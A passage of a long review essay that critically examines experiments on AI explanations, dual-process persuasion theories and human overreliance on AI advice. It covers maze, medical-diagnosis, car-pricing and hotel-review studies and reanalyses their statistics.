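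*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes a music recommender by Millecamp and colleagues that tailored its explanations to three traits of the listener, adjusting how detailed they were and whether they appeared automatically or on request. Letting people choose for themselves is safer, because nobody has to predict what each person wants. A button for more detail serves both someone who wants every factor and someone who wants only the main one.

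All of this advice aims to give people explanations they like, but the explanations they prefer may not be better in other ways. Winikoff's participants trusted the systems more after reading contrastive explanations than after reading full ones (median 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone), even though people preferred the full version in two of the six scenarios. This result deserves some caution because he excluded 27 people whose answers about trust were inconsistent.

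The comments about the loan point to a greater risk. If people favour explanations that give the reasons they already believed, a system that learns their tastes could confirm their mistakes. Ahn and colleagues recognise this, and recommend the clickable details partly to counter it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead use the answer the person would probably have given as the foil, so that the explanation covers the difference between the AI's decision and the person's own reasoning. For the loan applicant who is sure that only income matters, it would concentrate on whatever else had counted against her, even though she might not have ranked that explanation first.

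## Experiments built on two-route theories of persuasion

Several other teams have used the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) or dual-process theory to design experiments on AI explanations or interpret the results. Both theories imply that the quality of an explanation matters more to people who are motivated and able to think about it. The 1981 exam experiment could test this because it varied both argument quality and personal involvement. Most of the AI experiments varied only one of these factors or neither, and the teams then used the theory to interpret the results.

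### A mood meter that surprised its users

For *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a web page called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured the words the system had counted, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Both versions used the same simple model, which gave weights to 600 words and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

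In the first study, 74 people saw a demonstration of both versions and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After they had used both to write about an emotional experience, half preferred each version. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire didn't differ between the versions. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge had a better opinion of the system because they saw less of it and wrongly thought it took the whole passage into account.

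In the second study, the researchers interviewed twelve students and could analyse ten of the interviews. The students thought aloud as they used the E-meter, and several were puzzled that it coloured the word "I" as slightly negative. The colouring had some basis, since people use "I" more when they feel low. One student noticed that most of the coloured words were green but the gauge leaned towards negative, and after more thought realised that "upset" carried more weight than the mildly positive words.

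From comments like these, Springer and Whittaker suggest that people start with a simple guess about how a system works and look into the system only when something contradicts that guess. They liken this to switching from fast to slow thinking, or from the peripheral to the central route. The idea is plausible, but they offer it tentatively, and the study didn't vary how surprising the system was, how good its explanations were or how motivated the students were. Asking the students to think aloud may also have made them reason more than usual.

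If the idea is right, people can't rely on surprise to know when to scrutinise an explanation. The colouring of "I" surprised people even though it was correct, while an empty explanation that matches their expectations wouldn't surprise them. This is a weakness of progressive disclosure, the design Springer and Whittaker recommend. It shows users a short explanation first and lets them click for more detail, so it depends on them noticing that they need it.

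### An AI doctor's reasons

Liu, Wang and Peng (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors' Information Quality on Patients' Intentions*, did vary explanation quality. They showed 240 adults in China a made-up online consultation about stomach pain and nausea after meals. The AI doctor always diagnosed indigestion, but the researchers varied two things:

- **Argument quality.** In the weak version, the AI said that it had analysed the symptoms, "considered a number of possibilities" and reached the diagnosis. The strong version added that pain and nausea half an hour after a meal may come from too much stomach acid or from food moving poorly through the gut.
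- **Transparency.** One introduction described the AI doctor in general terms. The other said that its makers had trained it on hundreds of millions of consultations, and that it was over 90% accurate while human doctors were less than 70% accurate at first diagnosis.

The weak argument is close to a placebic explanation, because considering a number of possibilities could lead to any diagnosis. Sixty people saw each combination and rated the AI's expertise and their trust in it from 1 to 7.

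| Introduction | Argument | Perceived expertise | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Weak | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| General | Strong | 5.49 | 5.27 |
| Detailed | Weak | 4.76 | 4.72 |
| Detailed | Strong | 5.87 | 5.74 |

On average, the strong argument raised perceived expertise by 1.13 points, or about one standard deviation, and the detailed introduction raised it by 0.39. So people distinguished a diagnosis with a reason from one without, even though each person saw only one version. In the Social Security experiment, by contrast, people were about equally satisfied with an AI agent whether its explanations were placebic or informative. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues first asked participants how informative, helpful, valuable and persuasive the diagnosis was, which could have drawn attention to a missing reason.

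Liu and colleagues treat the argument as the central route and the introduction as a peripheral cue, and conclude that the central route matters more. The experiment can't support this, because they didn't vary motivation or ability and so couldn't tell which route anyone took. The argument may have had a larger effect because its two versions differed more. In the researchers' checks, the strong argument scored 1.39 points higher than the weak one for quality, while the detailed introduction scored 0.65 points higher than the general one for transparency.

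It's also debatable whether the medical reason or the accuracy rate is the cue. A patient who knows nothing about stomach acid may be impressed by the medical language without being able to judge the reason. For that patient, a 90% accuracy rate could be the most relevant fact on the page.

The effects of the argument and the introduction didn't interact significantly (p = .91). The strong argument added 1.15 points after the general introduction and 1.11 after the detailed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these gains is roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a moderate interaction in either direction remains possible. Even a precise estimate of zero interaction wouldn't count against the ELM, since the introduction wasn't meant to make people think harder.

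The researchers also asked whether people would use an AI doctor for an independent diagnosis. In their path model, a strong argument raised perceived expertise (0.444), expertise went with trust (0.845), and trust went with the intention to use the AI doctor (0.679). The product is the indirect effect of the argument on intention:

0.444 × 0.845 × 0.679 ≈ 0.25

For the introduction, the first coefficient is 0.157 and the product is 0.09. Liu and colleagues report this as a significant effect, but the direct correlation between the introduction and people's intentions was only 0.075, which isn't significant. So there is little evidence that telling patients about accuracy made them more willing to use the AI. The path from expertise to trust is also so strong that the two sets of questions may have measured nearly the same opinion. Because the diagnosis never changed, the study can't show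 whether a fluent reason would also have made a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### Explanations of car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received recommendations from an AI, and 102 people also saw explanations of how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers wanted the AI to make clear errors, but their original model was right 98% of the time, so they altered some of its input data to make it wrong for half the cars.

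The researchers counted what they call negative consultations, in which a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. For example, someone correctly thinks a car is worth more than $15,000, but switches after seeing a lower estimate from the AI. In a positive consultation, the person starts with the wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one. Negative consultations are one kind of overreliance. Another is accepting a wrong AI recommendation that matches one's own initial answer. On average, participants made 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations over the twelve cars.

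The researchers fitted a path model, which gave the standardised estimates below. Transparency here means how well people felt they could see the AI's reasoning, and responsibility means how far they held the AI responsible for the outcome.

| Path | Estimate | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations → transparency | 0.192 | .006 |
| Transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | < .001 |
| Transparency → responsibility | 0.664 | < .001 |
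| Transparency → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 | .045 |
| Trust → negative consultations | 0.265 | .019 |
| Responsibility → negative consultations | 0.327 | < .001 |

The effect through trust is 0.796 × 0.265 ≈ 0.21, and the effect through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 ≈ 0.22. Together they outweigh the direct effect of −0.26, giving a total of 0.43 − 0.26 ≈ 0.17. People who found the AI more transparent therefore made more harmful switches overall. Matschak and colleagues interpret this to mean that transparency helps people to check the AI, but also makes them trust it more and feel less responsible for the answer, so they check less.

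The experiment only partly supports this appealing account of why explanations often fail to reduce mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned only the presence of explanations. Its correlation with negative consultations was 0.105, below the 0.14 or so needed for significance with 200 people. The rest of the model depends on differences in people's answers to a questionnaire they completed after the task. Someone who switched often might report more trust in the AI because they had followed it.

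The protective effect of transparency is especially fragile. On its own, transparency was associated with slightly more negative consultations (a correlation of 0.139), and the sign reversed only when the model held trust and responsibility constant. Transparency and trust had a correlation of 0.77, so not many people can have found the AI transparent but incompetent.

Matschak and colleagues also stress that trust and responsibility predicted negative consultations but not positive ones. However, the total effects of transparency on the two kinds of consultation were almost identical (0.173 and 0.174). A simpler reading is that people who felt they understood the AI switched to its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Extra deference can't be expected to help when the AI is right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. The same deference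 would have done much more good than harm with the original model, which was 98% accurate.

Matschak and colleagues call dual-process theory an "interpretive lens" and acknowledge that they didn't measure either type of thinking. They also didn't vary the quality of the explanations or people's motivation or ability. Their claim about responsibility would be easy to test by telling some participants that they'd have to justify their answers.

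### Long answers and visible reasoning

Language models can now show pages of reasoning with an answer, which gives people more to evaluate and be impressed by. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared answers shown with no, brief or extensive reasoning. In one phase, participants also had crucial information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked.

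| Agreement with the AI | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the extra information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| With the extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, although persuasion research generally finds that more elaborate arguments persuade better. The extra information is the closest thing here to a change in ability. It made people disagree with the AI more often, but it does not seem to have made them more resistant to the AI's reasoning. Extensive reasoning reduced disagreement by about a fifth in both phases, without the information (from 11.3% to 9.3%) and with it (from 22.7% to 18.3%).

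Length did matter in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which varied the length and correctness of a language model's answers. When the model was wrong, people were more likely to reach the right answer after reading a medium-length response than a short or long one. The ELM can explain this, since a short response may offer too little to examine, while a long one may tire people or look thorough. But it could have explained the opposite result just as easily, and it doesn't specify in advance what length counts as medium.

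The content of the reasoning may matter more than the amount. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer the user judged correct is wrong. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it produced afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Everyone could earn the same bonus for accuracy, so the study did not test how motivation changes the effect.

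Some researchers have measured motivation as a personality trait. *Graphionale* (2026) tested showing a model's reasoning as a graph. The graphs reduced over-trust more in people with a high need for cognition than in others (interaction −0.072, p = .009), but also increased their under-trust more (0.035, p = .032). The trait made no significant difference to the graphs' effect on appropriate trust or error correction. So the graphs seem to have made these people more sceptical in general, with only weak signs that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On verbal problems, they also found the graphs less satisfying and less helpful, even though the graphs reduced their over-trust.

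*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that, of the traits on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion, low need for cognition had the clearest link with being persuaded. That fits the ELM only loosely, because people who dislike effortful thinking might rely on cues or might weigh the arguments badly. An experiment would have to vary the arguments and the cues to find out which.

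*PaperTrail* (2026) shows how easily dual-process theory can explain a result afterwards. Its interface linked claims in an AI's answers about research papers to supporting evidence, and was meant to encourage slow, analytical thinking. Participants trusted the AI less but relied on it just as much. The paper suggests that people defaulted to fast thinking because checking the evidence took too much effort. If reliance had fallen, the researchers could have used the same theory to say that the interface had encouraged slow thinking as planned.

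In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) propose three experiments based on the ELM but have no results yet. They plan to vary how confident a ChatGPT-style answer sounds, how much it elaborates and whether it is accurate, while recording people's physical responses. Recording attention could show more directly how people process an answer. But the proposed experiments don't vary people's motivation or ability.

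### One process or two?

Critics of the ELM object that it can fit almost any result. Petty and Briñol write in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that any feature of the source, message, recipient or context can affect attitudes through one of several processes. An expert's name might serve as a shortcut, count as evidence, bias people's thoughts or make them read more carefully. As Simply Psychology explains, a researcher can pick whichever role fits the data. The reasoning can also become circular if the only sign that people thought carefully is that argument quality affected their attitudes.

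Argument quality is hard to define. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that experiments on the ELM had mixed up an argument's strength with its valence, meaning how favourable its content is. The two can easily differ in an AI explanation. When the bank tells Jane that her debt repayments are over its limit, the reason may be strong but very unwelcome. If she gives it a low rating, she may be reacting to the news rather than to the strength of the reason.

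Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, go further and argue that there is only one process. In their "unimodel", people always reason from evidence to a conclusion using an "if this, then that" rule. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that society should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and so agrees. Another believes that experts are right, and agrees because Smith is one. The ELM would usually assign the first listener to the central route and the second to the peripheral one. In the unimodel, arguments and cues both serve as evidence, and both listeners have drawn a conclusion from a premise they already held.

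Kruglanski and Thompson explain the usual findings by how hard each kind of evidence is to use. In most experiments the arguments were long and complex and the cues were short and simple, so unmotivated people might have used the cues just because they were easier. According to Simply Psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson argue that a long cue, such as an expert's résumé of several pages, sways only people who are thinking hard, much as a complex argument does.

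They also point out that some of the evidence for two routes covers only one of them. In a 1976 experiment, for example, distraction weakened the effect of argument quality, but the experiment didn't test whether distraction also weakens the effect of cues, as it should if both effects depend on the same process.

The best evidence for the ELM is a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter, which combined 134 effects. According to Simply Psychology, it broadly confirmed the central prediction that argument quality matters more when people process a message carefully, so the exam result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the unimodel predicts the same thing whenever the arguments are hard to follow, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that the effect requires two processes.

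Defenders of the ELM reply that it never required cues to be simple, and that the same information can be a cue or an argument, depending on the reader's state. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?* concludes that the unimodel neither repairs the ELM's supposed weaknesses nor explains anything the ELM can't, and that distinguishing processes helps predict when and how attitudes change. Kruglanski and Thompson answered fifteen commentaries in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*.

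The unimodel is flexible too. Kruglanski and Thompson hold that relevance is subjective, so if a cue has an unexpectedly large effect, they can say that people found it relevant. The practical difference for someone designing AI explanations is fairly small, since both theories imply that good reasons should be easy to follow. But the unimodel has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether "over 90% accurate" is an argument or a cue. Under the unimodel, the figure's effect depends on how relevant it seems to the patient and how much effort it takes to use.

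### What a decisive test would have to vary

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls for experiments that manipulate whether people process an AI's messages through the central or the peripheral route. Researchers can only do this indirectly, by varying the conditions that are supposed to determine the route. With AI explanations, they would have to independently vary the quality of the explanation and people's motivation and ability to think about it. The missing four-group experiment on stakes and placebic explanations would vary quality and motivation, as long as the empty and informative explanations had the same length and tone. To vary ability, researchers could first give some participants a short lesson on the subject, such as how credit scoring works.

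The AI would also have to be wrong in some cases, so that researchers could tell better judgement from a general rise in trust or suspicion. They would need to measure participants' thinking separately, perhaps by asking them what change in the facts would have changed the AI's decision.

Under the ELM, careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so the advantage of the informative explanation should grow most when people have both. If this three-way interaction were half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 250 people in each of the eight groups, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could add a surface cue without recruiting more people by splitting each group in two. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) already varies two of these factors, whether a model's reasoning is correct and how confident it sounds.

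Such an experiment would test what the ELM and the unimodel have in common. To choose between them, researchers would also have to vary how difficult the arguments and cues are. The table shows how higher motivation should change the difference between people's responses to the better and worse versions of each item.

| Item | ELM | Unimodel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, easy reason: good or poor | Gap grows | Little change |
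| Long, difficult reason: good or poor | Gap grows | Gap grows |
| Short endorsement: from an expert or an amateur | Gap shrinks | Little change, or shrinks if harder evidence is available |
| Long audit history of the AI: impressive or unimpressive | Gap shrinks, if the history is a cue | Gap grows |

The audit history gives the clearest contrast, and testing it alone would take only four groups. But if motivated people responded more to an impressive history, a defender of the ELM could say they had treated it as an argument. The result would count against the ELM only if its supporters had agreed beforehand that the history was a cue.

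## Rewards and risks: when people check the AI's reasoning

Two research teams tried to motivate people using AI advice by raising the stakes, and their results conflict. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). But when Johnson offered a larger bonus and described a disease as life-threatening, people accepted more wrong suggestions.

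### What checking costs and what it pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI is partly a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's suggestion against what they would gain, which is why few would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss. Many researchers instead treat overreliance as a built-in weakness, in which people accept what the AI suggests because they dislike mental effort.

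The paper sets out this cost-benefit account in words. A simple version in symbols is that checking is worthwhile when

p × d × B > C

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking exposes and corrects the mistake, B is what a correct answer is worth and C is the cost of the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking always works. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, checking gains 0.2 × 1 × 50 = 10 cents on average. Somebody who would pay 3 cents to avoid the effort should check. If a correct answer pays 1 cent, the gain is only 0.2 cents and the same person shouldn't bother.

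Raising the stakes increases B, but that doesn't make checking worthwhile if the other terms are unfavourable. An explanation that takes 15 cents' worth of effort to follow isn't worth checking even for the larger bonus. If the explanations for the AI's wrong answers look just like those for its right answers, d is close to zero and no bonus is large enough to justify checking.

This account is compatible with dual-process theory but also predicts when people will make the effort to think. It overlaps with the MOA model too, because B is a source of motivation, and a lack of time or knowledge raises C or lowers d.

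In earlier experiments, explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this could be because checking the explanations took too much work. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as estimating the calories without the AI.

### Five experiments with mazes

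Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes as the task because they need no specialist knowledge and can be made easier or harder. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In total, 731 online workers in the US took part.

Some people saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

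In the first experiment, 340 people worked on either a mix of easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), or only hard ones (50 by 50). Half of them saw highlighted paths. The second experiment added 170 people who were given explanations as written lists of steps, such as "left, up, right". In the fourth, 114 people worked on hard mazes and earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

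The published estimates appear to be differences in log odds, since they are too large to be differences in proportions. The last column of the table shows them as odds ratios.

| Overreliance was higher with... | ...than with | Difference (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium mazes, no explanation | Easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| No explanation, easy mazes | Highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
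| No explanation, medium mazes | Highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| No explanation, hard mazes | Highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Written steps, medium mazes | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written steps, hard mazes | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| 1-cent bonus, hard mazes | 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 means that somebody who accepts half of the AI's wrong suggestions on hard mazes without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted path. The larger bonus would lower the figure from 50% to about 28%.

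**Difficulty of the task.** Explanations clearly helped on hard mazes, where they also made people more accurate overall. It is less clear that explanations help more as the task gets harder. The estimated effects rise in the predicted order, from 0.16 on easy mazes to 0.92 and then 1.74 on hard ones. However, the difference between easy and hard mazes is 1.58 with a standard error of about 1.1, which gives an interval from roughly −0.6 to 3.7 that includes zero. The researchers count the easy-maze result as confirming that explanations make no difference there, but its interval is wide enough to include the effect found on hard mazes. People also rarely over-relied on the AI on easy mazes, so explanations had little over-reliance to reduce.

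Written steps contain the same information as a highlighted path but are harder to follow, because the reader has to trace them through the maze. They had no detectable benefit or harm compared with no explanation, so a long, technical-looking explanation didn't by itself make people more trusting here. The comparison with highlighted paths isn't fully randomised, because the highlighted-path group came from the first experiment and the researchers recruited the written-steps group later.

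The third experiment tested how far overreliance could fall, using 31 additional people on hard mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion, in about 45 chances. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people won't overrely if they know the AI is wrong. That's reassuring but not very useful to a designer, because a system that can mark its own mistakes has already detected them and could correct them instead.

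Each person in the fourth experiment worked for both the low and the high bonus, so the difference was easy to notice. Nussberger and colleagues also found larger effects of stakes when people saw several versions of a situation. The high bonus was generous too, since eight correct mazes would have doubled the basic pay of $4. Even so, highlighted paths reduced overreliance much more than the fiftyfold increase in the bonus did, with an odds ratio of about 12 in this experiment. Designers may therefore reduce overreliance more by making mistakes easier to see than by persuading people to care.

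This experiment varied both the bonus and the explanation, but the researchers tested them in separate models and had no hypothesis about whether one changes the effect of the other. So it is unclear whether higher pay makes people use explanations better or just makes them work harder at the maze, with or without an explanation. Each person also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level of pay.

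### What people would give up for an explanation

The last maze experiment measured demand for explanations by letting 76 people give up pay to get them. They chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving one for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The explanation option started at 50 credits, and the amount was meant to fall each time a person chose it and rise each time they declined it. After five choices, the amount should be near the point where the person has no preference between the two options. Somebody who ends at 70 credits is willing to give up 30 for the explanation.

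People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written steps (10 to 28). These are tiny amounts of money, because 100 credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes.

Oddly, the printed formula for adjusting the offers can raise the offer after a person takes the explanation. Each time the person takes it, the next offer is the average of the last two offers, starting from 50 and 0. The offer first drops to 25, then rises to (25 + 50)/2 = 37.5 if the person takes the explanation again. Taking the explanation all five times would leave the offer at about 33 credits, so the experiment could not measure a value above about 67 for an explanation. If the software really worked this way, it would probably have shrunk the differences between conditions rather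 than created them.

These participants had already tried the explanations, unlike Chan's participants, who misjudged an explanation's value before seeing it. They paid most for the kind that had reduced overreliance in the earlier experiments. In the Social Security study, by contrast, satisfaction ratings were nearly the same whether or not the explanations taught people anything. People might think harder about what an explanation does for them when they have to give up pay for it. Or these participants may have paid to save time, since tracing a highlighted path is quicker than solving a maze, and caught the AI's mistakes as a side effect.

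### Measuring appropriate reliance

The rate of overreliance in the maze studies is the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. It includes cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. To separate those cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They propose two measures:

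- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

Suppose a loan officer judges 20 files alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision on each.

| Officer's first answer | AI's advice | Files | Final decision |
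| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps the answer in all 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Switches in 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps the answer in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Keeps the answer in all 3 |

Relative AI reliance is 3/5 = 60%, and relative self-reliance is 3/4 = 75%. The officer looks worse on the simpler measure, the overreliance rate, which is 57% because the officer ended up agreeing with the AI in four of the seven files where it was wrong. But the officer gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only one of those four files. In the other three, the officer had already made the same mistake.

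Neither measure alone shows whether people can tell when the AI is right, because always following the AI gives a perfect score on the first and always ignoring it gives a perfect score on the second. People who can tell will switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The officer switches in 60% of cases where the AI is right and 25% of cases where it is wrong, a gap of 35 percentage points. A person who switched at random would have a gap of about zero.

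This changes how to interpret the results of Schemmer and colleagues. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half the reviews. Some also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
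| Advice and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

The people who got only advice were reluctant to switch answers in general and could hardly tell good advice from bad. They kept 72% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and 70% of their wrong answers when it was right. The researchers describe them as well able to recognise wrong advice because of the first figure.

Highlights raised relative AI reliance by 9.3 points (p = .05) and lowered relative self-reliance by a non-significant 2.4 points. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have followed the AI more, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. But the 95% interval for the change in self-reliance runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so a general increase in trust would also fit the data.

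Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure, or even on names for the outcomes. A table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, shows that when a person who was wrong correctly switches to the AI's answer, different schemes call this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". A reader comparing two studies of overreliance therefore has to check what each one counted.

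### Diagnosing imaginary animals

Johnson wanted a task that was closer to medicine than a maze is, but that people without medical training could still do. His participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in Blockies, computer-generated animals built from blocks. A Blocky was sick if its X-ray showed at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or stretched arms. The symptoms are a matter of degree, since healthy Blockies also have slightly bent spines.

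After a tutorial and some practice, people diagnosed 40 X-rays alone. They then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order, with an AI's recommendation for each. The AI was a real image classifier and classified 28 of them correctly. Johnson excluded seven people who had rushed and one whose data were corrupted, leaving 52 for the analysis, 24 with low stakes and 28 with high stakes.

The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and easy to treat, and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, and that the treatment was invasive and would distress animals that didn't need it. They could earn up to £4.50, and saw repeated on-screen reminders of the consequences and the bonus.

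The AI's advice made both groups more accurate, with no significant difference in accuracy between them. Contrary to Johnson's prediction, the high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations (r = 0.27), although they took longer over their decisions when they had its advice.

An r of 0.27 is usually called a medium effect, but the estimate is very uncertain. With 52 people, its p-value is almost exactly .05 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.5. Johnson also compared the groups on accuracy, overall agreement with the AI and agreement when the AI was right, and found no significant differences. A new experiment would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more if the true effect is smaller.

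The evidence that people took longer to decide may be even weaker. The paper reports a difference of 0.44 standard deviations with p ≤ .05. In groups of 24 and 28, a difference of that size would normally give a t-value of about 1.6 and a p-value of about .12, so either the reported difference or the reported p-value probably comes from an unusual calculation.

### Did the higher stakes feel higher?

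Johnson asked participants how important it was to them to make accurate diagnoses. The median answer was 5 in both groups, with no sign of a difference (p = .69). If the scale ended at 5, as others in the study did, at least half of each group gave the highest possible answer, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Johnson infers that the high-stakes group cared more about accuracy because they took longer to decide. That is possible, but people may also take longer because they are confused or anxious, or because there is more text on the screen.

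The two bonuses also required different levels of accuracy. People in the low-stakes group earned part of their bonus at 60% accuracy and all of it at 75%. In the high-stakes group, people needed 75% to earn any bonus and more than 90% to earn all of it. Always following the AI gave 70% accuracy, enough for a partial bonus with low stakes but none with high stakes. The high-stakes group therefore had a strong financial reason to overrule the AI sometimes, which makes their greater overreliance more surprising. Some of them may have decided that the target was out of reach and stopped trying, although the group took longer to make decisions, which would be odd if people had given up.

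The AI gave advice without explanations, so the experiment can show how people treat such advice when the stakes rise, but not whether higher stakes make them read an explanation more carefully or judge it better.

Because people in Johnson's study diagnosed the same X-rays twice, he could also calculate relative self-reliance, using the diagnosis without AI as the first answer. Unlike the published measure, this would show whether the AI led the high-stakes group to abandon more correct diagnoses or just made the same mistakes as them more often. The measure would be imperfect, since people may change their minds when they diagnose a difficult X-ray twice, even without advice.

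### Did thinking longer do harm?

Even if people in the high-stakes group thought longer and over-relied more, the extra thinking was not necessarily harmful. In Johnson's regression analysis, longer decisions had an odds ratio of 3.09, meaning that people did better when they took longer. The interaction with high stakes had an odds ratio of 0.32, which looks like a large harmful effect when read on its own. If low stakes is the baseline, the two must be multiplied to get the odds ratio for longer decisions under high stakes, which is about 0.99, or almost no effect.

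But an interaction is a change in another effect, like b3 in the moderation formula. With odds ratios, one multiplies to get the effect in the second group. The label "Stakes (high)" suggests that low stakes is the reference group, in which case the effect of longer thought is

- 3.09 with low stakes
- 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99 with high stakes.

On this reading, longer thought helped when the stakes were low and made no difference when they were high.

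Other ways of coding the groups don't show that longer thought did harm either. If high stakes were the reference group, longer thought would have helped with high stakes (3.09) and made no difference with low stakes (0.99). If the model coded the groups as −½ and +½, the effect with high stakes would be 3.09 × √0.32 ≈ 1.75, still a benefit.

The regression also can't show how thinking longer affects a decision, because Johnson assigned people to different stakes, not different thinking times. People tend to spend longer on cases they find difficult, and are more likely to get those wrong. If high stakes made them spend extra time mainly on the most doubtful X-rays, that time would appear to have no benefit even if it had helped.

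### Higher stakes with persuasive explanations

In a third study, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) did vary the stakes while showing explanations. They gave 302 people the hotel-review task, on which human accuracy is only about 55%. The AI was wrong about half of the 24 reviews. One group got only the AI's advice, another also saw highlighted words, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT.

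Everyone earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, so the difference between being right and wrong rose from $0.50 to $1.30. (People judged other reviews against the clock.)

The ChatGPT explanations were very hard to check. The researchers told ChatGPT whether to call each review genuine or deceptive and asked it to explain why in fewer than 50 words. It could have defended either label. One explanation was that a review praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides, which is true of many honest reviews.

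When people had money to lose, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. But those who read ChatGPT's explanations gave up more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Their relative self-reliance fell by 8% (p = .016, corrected for multiple comparisons). Johnson also reported longer decisions together with more overreliance.

Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat of losing money made people more sceptical of generic explanations. Scepticism could explain why these people also became about 5% less likely to accept correct advice, but not why they accepted more wrong advice. A general rise in trust could explain only the greater acceptance of wrong advice. If both changes are real, people became worse at telling when to switch to the AI's answer, though only the change in self-reliance was significant.

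The explanations may not have caused this drop. Relative self-reliance also fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation, and the difference between 6% and 8% is negligible. It stayed about the same among people who saw highlighted words. Each person's score was also very imprecise, because only about two reviews in each condition combined a correct first answer with wrong advice. The paper's accuracy results are also inconsistent, since a table gives identical figures for all three groups but the text says that people with ChatGPT explanations were significantly more accurate.

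### Higher stakes with advice that is nearly always wrong

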